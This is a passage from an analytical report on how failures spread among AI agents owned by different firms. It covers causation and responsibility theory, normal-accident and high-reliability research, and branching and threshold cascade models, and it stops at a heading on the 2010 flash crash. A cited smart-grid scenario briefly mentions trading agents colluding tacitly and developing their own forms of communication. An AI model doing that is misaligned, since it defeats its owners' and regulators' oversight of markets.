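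The number of suppliers receiving the orders also matters. If all 200 retailers buy from a single supplier, one check at that supplier produces the whole fall from 86.6 to 18 per cent. Changing one actor then makes a great difference, even though that actor didn't make the mistake. With fifty suppliers, all of them would need the check.

The weakest assumption is that failures are independent. If all the retailers use one sales feed with a 1 per cent chance of breaking each year, trouble is rare, but 200 false orders arrive together when the feed breaks. The receiving systems may be just as correlated if they share a model, and their average of nine in ten would then be a poor guide to how they perform that day.

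Even for a single event, the answer may not be a plain yes or no. Suppose the supplier had a 2 per cent chance of failing that winter anyway, and the false order raised it to 80 per cent. If the supplier then fails, nobody can be sure that it would have survived without the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's account of such cases, in which an event depends causally on an earlier one if it would have been much less likely without the earlier one. The false order easily meets this condition. But the 80 per cent figure applies only to one supplier in one winter, so it doesn't settle the risk test, which covers cascades anywhere in the market.

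### When the but-for test gives the wrong answer

The but-for test can miss an obvious cause if another cause would have produced the same outcome without it. In a standard example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so the bottle's breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, even though she plainly broke it. Philosophers call this preemption.

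When many firms share a flaw, one firm's mistake may cause harm that another's would have caused anyway. Suppose a second retailer's agent, also without a limit, tries to order 20,000 heaters five minutes after the first. The supplier has no capacity left, so its agent declines. Without the first order, the agent would have accepted the second, and the supplier would still have gone bankrupt. The first retailer could argue that its mistake made no difference.

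Halpern's definition, a revision of one he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, blocks this argument. Under it, a fact is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. Both the fact and the outcome must have occurred. There must be some set of other facts (possibly empty) such that, if they stay as they actually were and the fact changes, the outcome no longer occurs. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, dropping a cigarette and sneezing could together count as the cause of a fire.

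To apply this, write each event as a variable that is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. R₁ and R₂ stand for the two retailers' orders, A₁ and A₂ for the supplier's acceptance of each, and B for the bankruptcy. The story then has three equations:

- A₁ = R₁. The supplier accepts the first order if it arrives.
- A₂ = R₂ and not A₁. It accepts the second order only if it has not accepted the first.
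- B = A₁ or A₂. It goes bankrupt if it accepts either.

Both orders arrived, but the supplier accepted only the first and went bankrupt. If we remove the first order and hold A₂ at its actual value of 0, the supplier accepts nothing and survives, so the first order is a cause. Removing the second order changes nothing, whichever facts we hold fixed, because the supplier has already accepted the first, so the second retailer was reckless but did not cause this bankruptcy.

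If the supplier accepts two false orders at the same moment and either alone would ruin it, the ruin is overdetermined, and neither retailer's order passes the but-for test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that a test that changes one candidate cause at a time fails in both patterns. Halpern's revised definition treats the two orders together as the cause and each order as part of it, while the earlier versions treat each order as a cause by itself.

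Joint causes create the opposite problem. Halpern describes a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, so both pass the but-for test. The catchable-flaw version has the same structure, because the supplier goes bankrupt only if the retailer sets no limit and the supplier makes no check. Both omissions pass the test, so it can't be used to decide which one is the source of the failure.

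With 199 other flawed delegations in the market, the next trigger would come about six months later on average. If it would have ruined the same supplier, it is unclear whether correcting the first retailer would have prevented the bankruptcy or only postponed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thinks common sense holds that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Anyone who applies the but-for test to a common flaw therefore has to say how long a delay must be to count as prevention.

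Investigators usually trace a cascade link by link, which can mislead them about its causes. Lewis treated causation as transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. In a well-known counterexample, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, but it seems odd to call the boulder a cause of the walk. Likewise, a false order might lead a lender's agent to freeze a supplier's credit, which stops the supplier from overspending and keeps it in business. If causation is transitive, the false order caused the supplier's survival. Lewis accepted such conclusions, while others reject them. An unbroken chain in the logs is good evidence of what happened, but it may not settle what caused the final outcome.

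Any definition of cause still requires judgement about what to include. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that something is a cause only relative to a model, and that two reasonable models of the same events can give different results. If the model has no variable for the supplier's check, the missing check cannot be identified as a cause. Halpern considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better.

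His definitions also cover only models without feedback, but here the rivals' orders run down the stock, and the falling stock prompts more orders. An analyst can often remove such a loop by using separate variables for each point in time, so that orders at 10:00 affect stock at 10:05, which affects orders at 10:10.

### How much each firm contributed

When several firms are causes, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure of how much each contributed. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

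Suppose a supplier can absorb three false orders but not four, and ten retailers each send one in the same week. Six orders would have to be removed before any of the remaining four was decisive, so each retailer's degree of responsibility is 1/7. If only four arrive, each retailer's degree is 1. The degrees add up to about 1.4 in the first case and 4 in the second, instead of 1, so they cannot serve as shares of the damages.

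Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for a system's success, the system can survive the loss of a few. When the outcome is a harm, low degrees of responsibility mean that correcting a few components would not have prevented it. A responsibility of 1/7 means that six of the ten retailers could have set proper limits and the supplier would still have failed. This makes the structural reading of an event precise, because the lower the highest degree of responsibility among the firms, the more of them would have had to act differently to prevent the harm.

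The measure also depends on the choice of model. In the preemption case, the first retailer has responsibility 1 if the analyst may imagine the supplier turning down the second order despite having room for it. If the analyst rules that out as too unrealistic, the second order must be removed as well, and the first retailer's responsibility drops to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two values for Suzy.

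There is some evidence that people judge in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility than either a simple but-for model or one based only on how far off each player's count was.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person could have expected to bear given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have none, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, each retailer in the common-flaw version knew, or could have known, that it had a 1 per cent chance of starting a cascade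 that year, so each has a degree of blame of at most 0.01 for the March bankruptcy, including the 199 whose data stayed clean. These definitions cover only causal contribution and foresight. They leave out people's intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern agree a moral judgement would need, and they don't settle legal liability, which has its own rules.

### The case for calling it an accident

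The best argument for calling the cascade an "accident" is practical. In three of the four versions, someone owns an identifiable mistake and can fix it easily without asking permission. A widespread flaw may also have a single source. If all 200 retailers bought their agents from one vendor, the vendor could correct every agent by adding a default order limit in its next update. That routine change would cut the risk from 86.6 per cent to nearly nothing.

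However, the but-for test does not single out the retailer, because in the catchable-flaw version the supplier's missing check was just as necessary for the harm. Singling out the first mistake because it came first looks arbitrary. It also assigns the repair to the first firm, when a fix later in the cascade may be better.

A defender can answer that people rarely treat all necessary conditions alike, often for good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gardener who fails to water someone's flowers. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but most people blame only the gardener, who was supposed to do it. On this view, the retailer is like the gardener, because a buyer is supposed to know how much it wants to buy. The two rival retailers are like the Queen, because they could also have telephoned the supplier but nobody expected them to.

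This works well for the rare flaw. For the catchable flaw, it depends on what is normal in the trade. If suppliers normally query an order 40 times the usual size, a supplier that doesn't is also at fault, like the gardener. If suppliers stopped querying such orders when agents began accepting them within seconds, not checking is now normal and only the retailer looks at fault, even though the market has become more dangerous.

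### The case for calling it structural

Someone arguing that the failure is structural can start from the yearly figures, since next year's investigation will probably find a different retailer at fault. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* links the avalanche comparison to Andrew Critch's idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to much the same result whichever actors take part. The common-flaw market looks like such a process.

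But any harm with many independent sources fails the risk test in this way. Making one driver perfect would not measurably change the chance of a fatal crash somewhere in the country this year, yet most people still call crashes accidents. The result also depends on how widely one defines "such harm". An order limit lowers the yearly chance of a cascade that begins at this retailer from 1 per cent to zero, but it barely changes the chance of a cascade somewhere in the market.

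A cascade is a structural failure, then, only if incentives produce the flaws or stop other firms from catching them. Numbers alone don't establish this. Suppose that querying unusual orders costs a supplier $30,000 a year in sales lost to faster competitors. It saves the supplier $20,000 a year in expected losses, and saves its lender and parts makers another $40,000. The check benefits the group as a whole, but the supplier loses $10,000 a year by making it. A conscientious manager might introduce it anyway, but the next manager would have a financial reason to drop it.

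This premise separates the heater market from the roads example, and investigators can look for evidence of it, for instance by finding out whether suppliers that check orders lose customers. It also points to a different remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation rewards risky action, a coordinated change in behaviour is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. They say this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish violations. The heater suppliers would have to agree on what counts as an unusual order, detect those that skip the check and penalise them.

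The word "noticeably" in the risk test remains vague. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that the category would have vague boundaries.

### The case for a separate multi/multi category

The no-flaw version most strongly supports a separate category, because its harm disappears under a single owner even though the systems, the weather and the demand for heaters stay the same. The other versions support it less directly. A single owner could still end up with most of the surplus, but it could also cancel the order internally or correct 200 agents with one instruction, which separate owners can't do.

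A critic can reply that a cell defined by the number of actors describes a failure's setting rather than its cause, much as "it happened at sea" doesn't explain a shipwreck. A missing limit, an unchecked order and a loan ruined the supplier, and each would be a cause whether the systems had one owner or five. In the no-flaw version, the cause is competition for scarce stock, which "structural" already describes well.

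A category can be useful because it groups problems that share remedies. Shah and colleagues define their risk areas this way, grouping pathways to harm that similar measures can address, and they suggest that future work consider measures specific to combinations of areas. Some remedies for a cascade are agreements between principals, so they don't apply when one company owns all the systems. For example, firms could agree that an order more than ten times the usual size does not bind either side for 24 hours. They could also adopt a message format that shows whether an order reflects actual sales or stockpiling, or name somebody with authority to pause trading between their agents.

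These measures overlap with the norms and institutions that people already recommend for structural risks, but incentives need not be the obstacle. In the rare-flaw version, the retailer and the supplier would both have gained from a 24-hour hold, but they lacked a shared procedure. Critch and Krueger mention a precedent in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy and created and governs internet protocols by "rough consensus and running code". Conversely, the structural pressures behind the Uber crash arose around a single company's system.

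Firms with human buyers have always needed such arrangements too, which counts against any claim that AI created the category. The category is also narrower than its name suggests. An order limit works equally well under one owner or many, so there is no reason to label the flaw that starts a cascade multi/multi. A right to withdraw from another firm's binding order is useful only between separate owners, and it affects how the cascade spreads.

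## Accident theory and mathematical models of spreading failure

Failures spread through connected systems long before anyone gave tasks to AI agents. Sociologists and engineers have studied how this happens in power plants and aircraft, and physicists and economists have modeled it mathematically. Their work helps explain why the same false order could ruin a supplier in one market and do almost no harm in another.

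### Complexity and tight coupling

The best-known theory of such accidents grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described technologies by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot immediately see or understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part affects the others so quickly that there is little time or slack to intervene.

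A system can have one property without the other. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam and a university as examples. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, nobody can hold back the water, but everybody understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because its staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

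Perrow is concerned with systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Any part can fail, so engineers add safeguards. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and defeat the safeguards, and tight coupling lets the damage spread. Perrow calls this a system accident. In the far more common component failure accident, a part fails and the damage follows a path engineers already understand.

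Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because extra effort cannot rule them out, however rare they are.

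The heater cascade resembles a system accident in some ways, because the missing limit, the bad sales figures and the other firms' rules would each have done little harm alone. But Perrow's category is narrow. *Accidents, Normal* excludes even the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Leaving out an order limit is also avoidable, so by this standard the rare-flaw version of the cascade is a component failure accident that spread. The no-flaw version is closer to a true system accident, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong. Perrow did not write about such cases, but his distinction seems close to the one between harm from a flawed delegation and harm from interaction alone.

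Many of Perrow's examples are plants or ships with one operator, but later writers extended the theory to groups of organisations. *Accidents, Normal* describes the sociologist Lee Clarke's study of a dioxin-contaminated 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. The contamination was a simple component failure, but the organisations that responded fought over its cause, who was responsible and who controlled the clean-up, and one failure to deal with it led to another. A market of agents could go wrong in the same way after the first error is discovered, for instance if five firms argue about whose order to cancel.

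Perrow also identified a dilemma that gets worse when the systems have different owners. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity favours local control, because only people close to the equipment can understand an unexpected interaction. He found no clear solution short of a costly redesign. In the heater market, the supplier's staff know their own order book and the lender's staff know the credit line, but no one has both a view of the two and the authority to stop trading.

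### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Another group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and firefighting teams. They called these high-reliability organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list the four traits that this research credits for the good record:

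- Leaders put both safety and performance first, and everyone agrees on these goals.
- Staff at every level can act in an emergency, within a clear chain of command.
- The organisation learns from accidents and near misses, and from imagined ones.
- It duplicates important equipment and assigns more than one person to important checks.

If these traits were enough to ensure safety, accidents in complex and tightly coupled systems would not be inevitable. Dulac and colleagues doubt that the research supports this, because they think the organisations it studied are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers decoupled it. They split the sky into sectors, limited the interactions between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. *Accidents, Normal* reports that the political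 scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

The four traits also assume a single organisation. Five firms whose agents trade with each other have no common leadership to set priorities, and any of them may keep a near miss secret. One practice from aircraft carriers might still transfer. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but, as Dulac and colleagues point out, cannot order one to go ahead. A market could similarly let any firm's agent put a suspicious transaction on hold but not force one through.

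Dulac and colleagues also think that Perrow is too pessimistic. Perrow argues that safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Dulac and colleagues reply that this is mainly an argument against redundancy, meaning spare parts and backup devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling, and some protections work without anyone predicting what will go wrong, as lifeboats do whatever makes a ship sink. A 24-hour hold on very large orders also gives people time to react, whether the order results from a broken sales feed, a typing error or something nobody has thought of.

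Their deeper objection is to the idea that accidents begin with something breaking. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as designed. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal, which the software took as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines too early. Nancy Leveson, one of the three writers, has developed an accident model called STAMP for such cases. In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control over how the parts of a system interact, and a broken part is only one form this can take. Control includes designs, procedures and regulation as well as a person's ability to shut a machine down.

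This would lead an investigator of the heater cascade to ask which limits should have held across the whole market and who could have enforced them, rather than trace the chain back to the first mistake. One such limit might be that no supplier borrows against orders that no human has confirmed. Probably nobody could have enforced it. The supplier could have adopted it alone, but the retailers could not have imposed it, and the lender's agent looked only at the total value of orders. Dulac and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. People made separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, each of which could be reasonable in its own setting, without knowing how the decisions would combine.

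### Normal accidents with AI systems

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Many AI systems are opaque, so operators have to infer what is happening inside them from their behaviour. They also act very fast, especially where they compete, so a human supervisor may be too slow to stop an error.

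Maas describes two problems that make it harder to learn from experience. Operators may not know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, so they may get few warnings before a serious failure. People also come to trust automated systems and approve their requests out of habit. Maas's example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while its human operators were nominally in charge. Similarly, a supplier that asks an employee to approve every large order may gain little if the employee routinely approves them without reading them.

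Maas allows for two exceptions. The first applies when a slow human organisation has to carry out an AI system's recommendations. For example, an algorithm may give a court a biased risk score, but the court acts slowly enough for somebody to find the error. The second applies when everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has reason to share lessons, as in healthcare. Maas thinks neither exception holds in a competitive setting such as a battlefield.

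Commerce lies somewhere in between. The heater retailer and its supplier compete with other firms, but neither wants a false order to go through. Tight coupling is also partly a choice. A supplier that waits until overnight to buy components, instead of buying them within seconds, gives everyone several hours to find a mistake. Maas wrote before companies began using language-model agents widely, and argued from the features of the technology, without a record of cascades among such agents. Maas gave reasons to expect accidents, but no indication of how often they will happen or how far they will spread.

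### How far a failure spreads on average

A simple branching model puts numbers on this. Suppose that the output of a failing system reaches k other systems, and that each of them takes up the error with probability p, independently of the rest. The first failure then causes R = kp further failures on average. Each of those causes R more, so the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

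as long as R is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the mean size of an outbreak, as *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* explains. If each failure reaches five other systems, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a system takes up the error (p) | Further failures per failure (R) | Mean total of failures | Chance that the error never leaves the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
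| 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 | 44% |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 20 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | No limit | 24% |

Raising p from 0.15 to 0.19 makes the average cascade five times as large. At p = 0.20, R reaches 1 and the formula no longer applies. Above that value, a cascade can keep growing as long as there are new systems to reach.

Cascades vary widely in size. When p is 0.19, the mean is 20 systems, yet about half of all cascades involve only one or two, and a few very large ones raise the average. Even when p is 0.25, about 55 per cent of cascades die out by chance. A firm could therefore see several errors die out in a market where the next one might spread everywhere.

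Real markets are finite. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* includes two simulated outbreaks in groups of 50 people, with R at 1.5 and 2.5. Both took hold and ended only when many transmissions were going to people who had already caught the infection. In a market, growth without limit would likewise mean growth until most of the exposed firms had acted on the error.

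R depends on the whole market, so one firm can usually do little to change it. If 100 similar firms each take up errors with probability 0.25 and one of them starts catching every error, the average probability falls to 0.2475 and R falls from 1.25 to about 1.24. If all of them catch half the errors that now get through, R falls to 0.625 and the mean cascade involves fewer than three systems. When R is well below 1, most of the harm stays near the firm that made the mistake, and correcting that firm prevents most of it, but when R is above 1, a mistake at any firm can spread through the whole market.

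Engineers have used the model to study blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) applies it to simulated failures on a standard test network with 118 connection points. The paper estimates the overall rate of spread by dividing the number of failures caused by other failures by the total number of failures. If a log of agents' errors showed 100 original errors and 300 that followed from them, R would be estimated at 300/400, or 0.75.

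Their main addition is to track different kinds of failure together, such as broken lines and customers without power. They found that the simulated grid was closer to the point of unlimited spread when they accounted for how one kind of failure causes another. The same could happen with false orders and bad loans. Suppose each false order causes an average of 0.6 further false orders and 0.5 bad loans, and each bad loan causes an average of 0.6 further bad loans and 0.5 false orders. Each failure then causes an average of 1.1 further failures, so the cascade can grow without limit. An analyst who studied only orders, or only loans, would find an R of 0.6 and wrongly conclude that errors die out quickly.

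Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the branching model does not represent the physical process behind a blackout. Other simulations suggest that this can matter a good deal. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports a simulation of the SciGRID network in which nearly 98 per cent of blackouts at a moderate load, and 90 per cent even at a high load, involved a single disconnection. The branching model would predict many small steps instead. A blackout can be large because one break cuts off many customers, and a false order can do great damage in one step if it ruins the only supplier of an essential part. In such cases, the number of failed systems would be a poor measure of the harm.

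### Systems that respond to several signals

In the branching model, one bad message can be enough to make a system fail, whatever other messages it receives. Many decisions depend instead on how many others have acted. A purchasing agent that follows ten competitors may ignore a single large order but start stockpiling when three of them do. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies a network in which every member, or node, follows such a rule. Each node observes its neighbours and switches from "off" to "on" when the fraction of them that are on reaches a threshold.

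If the threshold is 18 per cent, an agent with five neighbours switches when one of them does (20 per cent), but an agent with six does not (about 17 per cent). Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single neighbour can switch it, and stable otherwise. A small shock can spread at first only through vulnerable agents, so a large cascade needs a connected group of them that extends through the network.

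Large cascades become possible when R > 1, counting only vulnerable nodes. An error that travels along a link is more likely to reach a node with many neighbours, and a node with k neighbours can pass the error on to the other k − 1. If s is the share of nodes with k neighbours, v is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours per node, the condition is that the sum of k(k − 1)sv over all values of k is greater than z.

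Adding links has two opposite effects on this sum. It raises k(k − 1), because an error has more ways out of each node, and it lowers v, because each neighbour is a smaller part of what a node observes. Large cascades therefore occur only when the number of links is between a lower and an upper limit. Below the lower limit, the network consists of separate pieces and an error cannot get from one to another. Above the upper limit, almost every node has too many neighbours for one of them to switch it.

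Just below the upper limit, the network absorbs nearly every shock, but a rare one can make almost all of it fail. Most shocks immediately reach stable nodes and go no further. Very rarely, one hits the connected group of vulnerable nodes and switches all of them on. The stable nodes then have several neighbours that are on instead of one, so they switch on too, and their many links carry the cascade through the rest of the network. In Watts's simulation of a network of 1,000 nodes with about six neighbours each, only one shock in 1,000 trials set off a cascade like this, and it spread to essentially the whole network. Nothing about the shock itself would have distinguished it from the others beforehand.

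A good record is therefore weak evidence that such a market is safe. If one error in 1,000 sets off a market-wide cascade, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 500 errors will do so. The rarity of cascades also makes it harder to identify the initiating flaw. Investigators would find a defect in the delegation that started the cascade, but hundreds of earlier delegations may have had the same defect without any consequence. *Accidents, Normal* similarly criticises accident investigations for blaming the conditions found at the plant that failed without examining plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

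The two models differ on the effect of adding connections. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of this mathematics, notes that a higher average number of links helps an epidemic to spread but can prevent a threshold cascade. Which model applies to an AI agent depends on how the agent makes decisions. The heater supplier's agent accepts any valid order from a customer that can pay, so each new customer is another way for an error to get in. A rival's agent that compares many signals before it stockpiles may become more stable as it receives more signals.

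A market will often contain agents with low thresholds and agents with high ones. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, let thresholds vary from node to node and found that the effect of extra links depends on how many nodes have low thresholds. If enough do, extra links make a cascade easier. So the advice to connect agents to more sources of information could backfire in a market where many agents act on the first signal.

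### Why one firm's care depends on another's

Both models treat the probability that a system passes on an error as fixed. In practice, firms decide how much to spend on preventing errors, and the return on that spending depends on what other firms do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this problem as a game. Its main example is airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but have no time to check bags transferred from connecting flights.

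In a simple example, two firms have agents that trade with each other, and each firm could suffer a loss of 100. An unprotected firm has a 0.1 chance of causing that loss to itself and a 0.3 chance of causing it to the other firm. Protection costs 8 and stops a firm from causing either loss, but it does not shield the firm from outside errors. A firm's expected costs are as follows.

| | The other firm protects | The other firm does not protect |
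|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 8 | 8 + 30 = 38 |
| This firm does not protect | 10 | 10 + (0.9 × 30) = 37 |

If the other firm protects, protection is worth buying, because it costs 8 and saves 10. If the other firm does not, protection saves only 7, so it is not worth buying. Both firms protecting and neither firm protecting are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. But each firm pays 8 if both protect and 37 if neither does.

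The saving falls from 10 to 7 because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second failure does no further damage, as when a bomb destroys an aircraft. There is a 30 per cent chance that the other firm's error will cause the loss anyway, which would waste the firm's own care, so only 70 per cent of the original benefit remains. The assumption suits a bankruptcy, which a firm can suffer only once. If the losses added up instead, each firm would face a cost of 40 if neither bought protection, and protection would be worth buying whatever the other firm did. The game therefore describes ruinous failures better than a stream of small mistakes.

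The problem can get worse as a firm gains trading partners. If a firm has ten unprotected partners and each has an independent 0.3 chance of causing the loss, the chance that none of them does is under 3 per cent. The firm's own protection is then worth only about 0.28 instead of 10. Kunreuther and Heal find the same pattern in computer networks, where the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of insecure machines increases. The effect is weaker for airlines because a dangerous bag can go to only one of the other carriers, and each carrier is a less likely destination when there are more of them.

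Lower costs make it easier to escape. If protection cost 4 instead of 8, the firm with ten partners would buy it once at least eight of them were protected. Kunreuther and Heal discuss this kind of tipping, in which enough firms invest to make investing worthwhile for the rest.

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a firm that trusts the others to protect themselves wants to do the same, so credible assurance may be enough to make them all careful. Without it, carelessness is a structural problem that can persist even though every firm would prefer a market in which all of them were careful. In the earlier example of the supplier that lost money by querying unusual orders, an agreement between suppliers would have needed penalties. An investigator who finds that no firm in a market had order limits can't tell from that alone which of the two situations it was.

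### Failing together without a cascade

Common-cause failures come from a shared defect, so they can affect several components without spreading from one to another. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had installed new oil plugs without their O-ring seals. The aircraft had three engines so that it could survive the loss of one, but this gave no protection when the mechanics made the same mistake on all three.

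AI agents that use the same model can share a defect. Suppose three firms' agents check an order one after another, and each misses 10 per cent of false orders. If their misses are independent, one false order in 1,000 gets past all three. If they use the same model and miss exactly the same orders, 100 in 1,000 do. The second and third checks then catch nothing that the first missed, although each agent tested separately would still miss only 10 per cent.

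Duplication is especially weak against a flawed instruction. Dulac and colleagues note that most accidents involving software come from errors in its requirements, where the program does what its makers intended, but they intended the wrong thing for the circumstances. A second copy would do the same thing, so if a vendor supplies purchasing agents without a default order limit, running two of them and comparing their answers will not reveal the missing limit.

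Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. To distinguish them, an investigator can ask what would have happened if the systems had been unable to communicate. A cascade would have stopped at the first firm, but a common-cause failure would have happened anyway, so the firms need to repair the shared part or use different ones. Timing is also a clue, because failures in a cascade follow each other along the links between systems, while a shared defect can appear everywhere at once. Timing isn't conclusive, though, since copies of one agent may fail hours apart if each fails when it first receives a certain kind of input.

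Shared defects can also make a cascade much larger than the average value of p would lead one to expect. Suppose that on nine days out of ten each agent takes up an error with probability 0.10, but on the tenth day the errors are a kind the common model handles badly, and the probability is 0.60. The average is still 0.15. With five links per system, R is 0.5 on ordinary days and 3 on the bad day. Using the average gives an R of 0.75 and an expected four failures per cascade, but one error in ten could spread through most of the market.

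*Looking Forward*, a chapter by Xing and Lin (2025) on the reliability of AI agents, recommends checking an agent's conclusions with several independent mechanisms. It also proposes checkpoints where a system must pass certain tests before others may rely on its output. A checkpoint might send an uncertain prediction to a person. For the heater market, a rule that compares each order with the customer's past orders might be a better second check than another language model, because it is unlikely to miss the same errors. The chapter covers the layers of an AI system and its teams of agents, and it presents these measures as directions for research, so how well they work between separate firms has yet to be shown.

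### A smart-grid scenario

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) used scenarios in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* to look for risks that arise from many agents acting together. In a scenario about a smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents trade and help manage power, they identify four patterns: trading agents that follow each other and make prices volatile, tacit collusion in the energy market, chaotic price movements among agents of different kinds, and forms of communication that the agents develop themselves. They also warn that a mistake in a decentralised grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout.

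Only the blackout clearly starts with a mistake. The four patterns could all arise among agents that work as their owners intended, so they are closer to the no-flaw version of the heater cascade than to its other versions. The scenario explores what could happen, but it doesn't estimate p or R for a real grid and can't show which of these patterns is most likely.

### Where AI agents depart from the models

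The formulas assume that systems behave in fixed ways, but AI agents often don't. An agent can check a message before acting on it, for example by asking a customer to confirm an order. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, airlines generally don't check transferred bags, but the Israeli airline El Al does. If every receiving firm did the same, the chance of contamination would fall and each firm would benefit more from its own care. However, agents that can check may not do so unless asked, as Shekkizhar and colleagues found in the runs they studied. Experiments that trace errors between agents can provide realistic values of p, but only for the models and instructions tested.

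Agents can also adapt while a cascade is under way. In Watts's model, a node that has switched on stays on, but a purchasing agent may cancel an order when it learns that the first order was false. If firms reversed half of the affected decisions before other systems acted on them, an R of 1.25 would fall to 0.625. Adaptation can make things worse, however, if a shortage lowers agents' thresholds for the next false alarm.

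Agents also transform what they receive, whereas in the basic branching model each failure is the same as the last one. In the heater case, orders turn into purchases and loans, and the amounts can change at every step. If R is 0.75, the average cascade involves four systems. If each system adds a tenth to the error it receives, as the supplier does with its safety margin, the expected total damage rises from 4 to about 5.7 times the original error. If each system adds half, the expected damage has no limit in the model, even though the average number of failures is still four. An agent that shrinks errors, perhaps by capping every purchase, lowers the expected damage. Measuring only whether an error got through would miss these changes in its size.

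Finally, agents and their owners can choose their partners. Watts kept links fixed throughout a cascade, but later work such as *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* lets them change. An agent that drops unreliable partners may stop a cascade. But if many agents move to the same well-regarded supplier, its next mistake can reach more of them.

The choice of partners also changes the incentives in Kunreuther and Heal's game. If customers can tell which firms protect themselves, and protection brings in extra business worth 2, its net cost falls from 8 to 6. Each firm then protects itself whatever the other does, so the outcome in which neither does is no longer stable. But if protection slows a firm down and loses it business worth 3, the net cost rises to 11. Protection saves a firm at most 10, so neither firm protects itself even if it trusts the other to do so.

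## Case reports from automated trading and pricing

The best-documented failures among automated systems with different owners involve much simpler programs than today's AI agents. Each program followed a fixed rule about when to trade or what price to charge, and none could check whether an order made sense. These failures are worth studying because electronic exchanges log the time of every trade and the accounts on both sides, online shops display their prices publicly, and regulators can make a firm explain which code ran on which server. Fixed rules are also close to what the mathematical models of cascades assume, so simple arithmetic can explain much of what happened.

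### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

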